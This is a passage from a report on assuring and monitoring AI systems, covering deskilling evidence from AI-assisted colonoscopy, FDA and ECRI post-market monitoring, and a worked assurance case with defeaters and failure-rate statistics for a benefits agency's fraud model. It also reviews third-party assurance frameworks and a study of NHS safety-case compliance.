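Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, and may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The Norwegian result doesn't exclude a real decline either. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after AI compared with before was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), and the lower end would mean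 a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

The evidence for deskilling is thin. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of it in only one clinical study, the Polish one. But the agency can easily check for it by repeating its test on closed files, without flags, every few months.

### What the FDA asks about real-world performance

The US FDA has not yet answered many of its questions about monitoring medical AI. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked which measures people use to judge AI devices in practice, what prompts a closer assessment, how they define and respond to declining performance, and how users' behaviour affects a device over time. It also asked how to use clinical outcomes when updating models. The document states that it isn't guidance and doesn't propose any policy change.

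Those questions are broader than the FDA's earlier principles. In 2023, van Amsterdam and colleagues pointed out that the monitoring in those principles seemed to focus mostly on how well a model predicts, which can't protect patients from harmful self-fulfilling predictions.

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA received more than 100 conflicting comments. Patients wanted stronger reporting after a device reaches the market, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. The American Hospital Association observed that the FDA's reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. A gradual decline in accuracy doesn't fit easily into any of them. The association suggested adding information about the algorithm's stability and matching the amount of monitoring to a device's risk.

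Olympus, which made the AI used in the Polish study, argued for relying on existing quality systems. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the company as saying that manufacturers already collect data such as device logs and complaints. That is a fair objection to duplicate paperwork, but logs and complaints would probably not show that doctors find fewer adenomas when the device is switched off. Detecting this requires comparing doctors' results over time, which hospitals are better placed to do than manufacturers.

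In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and it took comments until October 19. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper and notes that it too is neither draft nor final guidance. According to the law firm Katten (2026), the paper raises the possibility of requiring manufacturers to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product. This would address the benefits agency's worry about supplier updates, though a device maker may have little control over when another company changes its model. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the FDA's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

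The FDA has also contracted ECRI, a nonprofit that works on healthcare safety, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on December 3, 2026. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, questioned how much protection a nominal human review provides, and urged hospitals to decide, before they start using a device, who can take it offline.

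Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, says that ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027 and will analyse 12 months of data and post its findings on public dashboards. If the 12 months begin only after recruitment ends, the full results won't be available before the spring of 2028.

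## Making the assurance case and deciding on use

Now that the agency has tested its caseworkers, run its exercises and finished its trial, somebody has to decide whether the results justify using the system, and on what conditions. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it for mistakes.

### A short case for the benefits agency

The assurance case starts with a top claim. The agency might claim that, over the next twelve months, the AI-supported system will give better results than the present practice without unacceptable harm to honest claimants. The claim also needs a context, which here is the model version from the trial, a caseload of about 100,000 claims, and caseworkers who have 30 minutes for each flagged file. Four subclaims support the top claim.

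| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: the system stops at least 300 more frauds a year than the present practice | In the trial, it stopped 460 more per 100,000 claims | Next year's fraudsters behave like last year's | Fraudsters learn what the model misses |
| Wrongful holds: caseworkers hold no more than 1% of honest claims | In the trial, they held 1.5% | Investigators can tell which held claims are honest | Investigators record honest people who miss a deadline as fraudsters |
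| Threat conditions: an unannounced update causes fewer than 50 additional wrongful holds | In the exercise, it caused 130 | Staff react as quickly in ordinary work as in an exercise | Staff were more alert because they expected something to go wrong |
| Recovery: at least 95% of cleared claimants get their money within five working days | In the trial, 705 of 720 did | The agency clears everyone it wrongly held | Some claimants give up before the investigation ends |

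The agency can't honestly make this case, because its results contradict two of the four subclaims. A summary that led with the 460 additional frauds could easily have hidden this conflict.

Suppose the agency then gives caseworkers 45 minutes per file and requires them to telephone the claimant before placing a hold, which adds about 1,250 hours of work a year. In a second trial, they hold 80% of the flagged claims that are fraudulent and 20% of those that are honest. Per 100,000 claims, the system now stops 1,120 frauds, still 320 more than the present practice, and wrongly holds 720 honest claims, or 0.7%. The agency also reruns old claims through the model every night, so staff notice an unannounced update after one working day instead of 60. If they still take five days to respond, the update causes 12 additional wrongful holds. All four subclaims now have evidence in their favour.

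### Doubts that would defeat the claim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of building these cases in which evidence in favour isn't enough. They call a doubt that could overturn part of the case a *defeater*. An *undercutting* defeater is a gap between the evidence and the claim, for example because investigators mistake missed deadlines for fraud. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as the 1.5% figure in the first trial.

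The people making the case must search for defeaters, which are doubts about the case, and deal with every one they find. They can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the case so that it no longer applies, or knowingly accept it as a remaining risk. They keep a record of the doubts and their answers so that a later reviewer can see what they considered. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case *indefeasible* when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion, apart from those someone has examined and accepted.

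They also want the subclaims together to guarantee the top claim, rather than just make it likely. The agency's four subclaims don't guarantee it, because all four could be true while most of the wrongful holds fell on disabled claimants, or while no claimant on hold got a reason or a hearing. The agency has to add subclaims on both points or narrow the top claim.

Another test is whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe compares the chance of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true with the chance of seeing it if *c* is false:

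[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

Suppose the agency offers its low number of successful appeals as evidence that it holds no more than 1% of honest claims. People whose claims are wrongly held rarely appeal, so a low number might be 90% likely if the agency is right and 80% likely if it is wrong. The score is 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06, so the evidence gives the agency almost no support. If a second investigator re-examined a random sample of holds, a good result might be 90% likely if the agency is right and only 10% likely if it is wrong, for a score of 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on these judgements. They think most of the benefit comes from asking informally how likely the evidence would be in each case.

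Numbers for the whole case are even more doubtful. If an official is 95% confident in each of six independent subclaims, the chance that all six are true is only about 74% (0.95⁶). If the subclaims might not be independent, adding up the six 5% doubts gives a more cautious figure of at least 70%. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases, all of which could produce implausible results. Their later paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2026), offers another method. A simpler approach is to count the doubts resolved, such as nine out of ten. As *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out, this doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds, and the tenth could be the one that matters. The agency should probably use such figures to find its weakest subclaim, not to justify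 the decision.

### How much a clean record proves

For some subclaims, the main evidence is that nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the agency claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 holds stop the wrong person's payment, and it has never seen this happen.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of under 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 cases if there are no failures, or about 47,000 if there is one.

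The revised system places 1,840 holds a year, so the agency would have to wait about 16 years to observe 30,000 of them. The same claim is much easier to test for ordinary payments, because the agency makes 30,000 in less than four months.

The 3/*n* rule also depends on conditions that a real agency may not meet:

- The cases must be independent. If the 30,000 cases came in 100 batches, and a fault would affect either a whole batch or none of it, the agency has really run 100 tests. The upper limit is then about 3%.
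- Future cases must resemble past ones. If a new kind of claim makes up 1% of next year's caseload and the system fails on half of them, the overall failure rate is 1 in 200, or 50 times the claimed limit.
- Somebody must notice the failures. If the agency detects only a tenth of them, 30,000 apparently clean cases support a limit of only 1 in 1,000.

Attackers break the second condition deliberately. A successful trick might appear in only one in a million random cases, but a fraudster who finds it will use it every time.

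*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims in the worst case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that assessors need other evidence to rule out less reassuring explanations for a record without failures.

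Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone can't give very high confidence because, as the first section explains, a record without failures supports predictions only for about as long as the record itself. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they calculate that even testing 1,000 copies of an aircraft system at once would take more than a century. Testing can give more confidence when there is already good reason to expect few faults. The agency lacks such a reason for its model but can get one for the payment system, where a few lines of ordinary software could compare the number of the claim on hold with the number of the claim the caseworker opened. Engineers can check that code completely, and a few months without a failure would then justify much more confidence.

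### Deploying, restricting, delaying or refusing

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Every subclaim stands, and the official accepts the remaining doubts | All 20 offices use the revised system |
| Restrict | The evidence covers only some claims, places or workloads | Four offices use it, with a cap on holds |
| Delay | More evidence could settle an important doubt | The agency first compares wrongful holds between groups |
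| Refuse | The evidence contradicts a subclaim, and no affordable change would fix it | Telephone calls made no difference, so the agency keeps its present practice |

The agency should have refused or delayed the first version. The second version is better than the present practice for anyone who gives a wrongful hold less than about 2.7 times the weight of a stopped fraud (320/120). If the comparison between groups is also satisfactory, the main remaining concern is that fraudsters will adapt. No trial can settle that in advance, because fraudsters won't have had time to learn.

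So the agency needs to ask, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, how much harm a wrong decision would do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. Suppose caseworkers stop making the telephone calls properly and wrongful holds return to their old rate of 1,440 a year. About 70 more honest claimants a month would be put on hold than under the present practice if the system were in all 20 offices, and 14 more if it were in four. The agency can start in four offices on weaker evidence than it would need for all 20, provided it counts the holds every week and is willing to stop using the system.

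Refusing to use the system also has a downside, because the agency would continue its present practice, under which it wrongly holds 600 honest claims a year. Nobody has asked the agency to write an assurance case for that practice.

### What the main frameworks ask about outcomes

An agency that doesn't want to design its own assurance process can use an existing one. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a process for outside assessors. They interview everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and collect data, code and documents. They then grade each stage of the work, from the original proposal to monitoring, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcomes.

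Assessors using the framework consider whether the AI brings a net benefit over the status quo, which many assessments leave out. The framework also has a separate overall grade for inadequate access, so a company that withholds its records can't get a favourable result. But "outcomes" here largely means what each stage of the work produced, such as data, models and experimental results. An organisation could score well on many of these before anyone had measured what happened to the people affected.

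Kim and colleagues tried the process on a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The interviews uncovered problems in both pilots. The firm's team had consulted users so little that one member described "building something that no one was asking for". A staff member at the housing agency wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. The researchers collected no outcome data in either pilot and interviewed none of the people who needed housing. Six experts thought the framework looked sound and usable. These findings are reasonable early evidence that the interviews can uncover problems, but they leave open whether the framework leads to better decisions.

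The US Defense Department's version, set out in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), starts from a claim instead of a set of grades. The top claim is that the system, when used within set limits, will deliver the results its users want and create no unacceptable risks. This claim must hold for as long as the system exists. Developers prepare an assurance plan, establish the case and maintain it while the system is in use. The framework combines safety, security, legal and performance evidence in one argument, because separate reviews can each approve a system but miss a weakness that involves more than one of their areas. For example, a security team might test a robot's software without considering that a misleading image could make it move dangerously.

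This comes closer to outcome-level assurance, and its definition of harm includes harm to individuals and society as well as to the mission. But the top claim has no comparator. If the benefits agency's intended outcome were to stop 1,000 frauds a year, its first version could pass, as long as somebody judged 1,440 wrongful holds acceptable. Kapusta and colleagues also count a system as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders are confident in the claim and have accepted the case, so the verdict depends heavily on who those stakeholders are. The paper is a proposal that leaves templates and worked examples to future work.

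It draws on a more general process from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government and employs one of the authors. Both emphasize managing risk and writing an assurance plan. MITRE's process is meant for many sectors, so it doesn't deal with the approvals that a military system needs. A civilian agency would probably find it easier to adapt, but would have to add its own comparator and thresholds.

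### The UK assurance market

The UK government wants an industry of third-party firms that can check AI systems independently. In its 2025 roadmap, it counted 524 companies in the AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It acknowledged that third-party firms made up a relatively small part of that market.

One obstacle is assessors' access to information. *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes the concern that without clear guidance, companies may err on the side of withholding information. In June 2026, the government launched a consortium under BCS, the professional body for computing. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills that assessors need and map the information they should be able to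 see. Work on all three was still under way when the trade body techUK reviewed progress in *One year on*. The benefits agency can hire an assessor now, but it can't yet check whether that assessor meets the consortium's standards.

The government is also paying for better measurement. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, reports a £10.5 million investment in a centre at the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's measurement standards. The science department's contract notice gives estimated dates of April 2026 to March 2030. The centre asked for evidence by October 9, 2026 on which testing problems to tackle first. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, a post about that call, explains that a buyer needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far they apply elsewhere. The call concentrates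 on technical methods and tools. These should improve the evidence about models, but an agency will still have to find out for itself what its caseworkers and claimants do.

### Who should make, challenge and accept the case

The team that runs the system should make the assurance case, since it knows the most about how the system works and will have to keep the case up to date. The supplier can contribute evidence about the model, but it doesn't control the caseworkers or the payment system.

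As Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, a separate team should write a *countercase*, which argues that the top claim is false. At the agency, that team should include someone who represents claimants. It also needs direct access to raw records and staff so that it doesn't have to rely on the agency's own account. The Ombudsman relied on such an account when investigating Robodebt.

The senior official responsible for both fraud losses and wrongful holds should then accept or reject the case, including each remaining doubt, in writing. The official should keep that responsibility even if an assessor's report is favourable.

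An assessor with good access may still be lenient if the supplier chooses and pays it, because it may want more work from that supplier. The agency could choose the assessor itself, agree a fee that doesn't depend on the result and bar the assessor from selling the agency repairs. Research on assurance also has this problem to some degree. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the centre that helped fund the Carnegie Mellon work.

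Many organisations would rather avoid third-party assurance. One expert Kim and colleagues interviewed couldn't "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to it. Requiring it by law, or as a condition of public contracts, would address that reluctance more directly than a voluntary code.

Liability affects what assessors are willing to write. An assessor who faces no consequences for a careless report has little reason to be careful, but one who could be liable for every wrongful hold will refuse the work or certify only something trivial. A sensible middle course is to make assessors liable for negligent checking and the agency liable for the harm its decisions cause. Missing paperwork can also create liability. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, think injured patients in England could cite a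 hospital's missing safety documents as evidence of recklessness.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Critics say that a team asked to argue that its system is safe will find evidence that it is, and will produce a long document that nobody uses. Supporters largely accept the first point. Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance, and propose searching for defeaters to counter them.

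Countercases are a good answer in principle, because a written case gives a critic something definite to attack, but there is little evidence that they work. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby described them as a new idea that still needed evaluation, and the successes they reported came from their own training courses and research projects. A team can also refute a list of weak doubts and leave out the serious one, so an outside challenger with access to the records matters more than the format.

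In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. Their study found that only 25.6% of digital technologies in NHS organisations were fully assured, a figure that has been widely repeated. They counted a technology as fully assured if it had both safety reports required by law, one from its manufacturer and one from the organisation that uses it.

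The 25.6% is the median across the 147 organisations that supplied enough data, so in half of them fewer than about a quarter of the tools had both reports. The share across all 9,292 deployments in those organisations was lower, at 17.3%, because organisations with many tools tended to do worse. About 70% of deployments had neither report.

The study covered all digital tools, not just AI, and relied on what organisations said about themselves. These organisations interpreted the rules so differently that some hospital trusts reported three tools and others more than 1,000. The study counted reports but did not judge their quality or measure harm to patients. A tool without reports may be safe, and Oskrochi and colleagues know of reports that were barely altered templates or copies from another organisation.

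So the finding is strong evidence that organisations often ignore a duty to write safety cases when nobody enforces it, but it can't show whether good cases make patients safer. A follow-up, described by BMJ Group in August 2026, found that NHS organisations had on average about one full-time safety officer each, and that people with other duties usually did the work. Safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training and may then have to tell a senior manager to delay a system the hospital has already bought.
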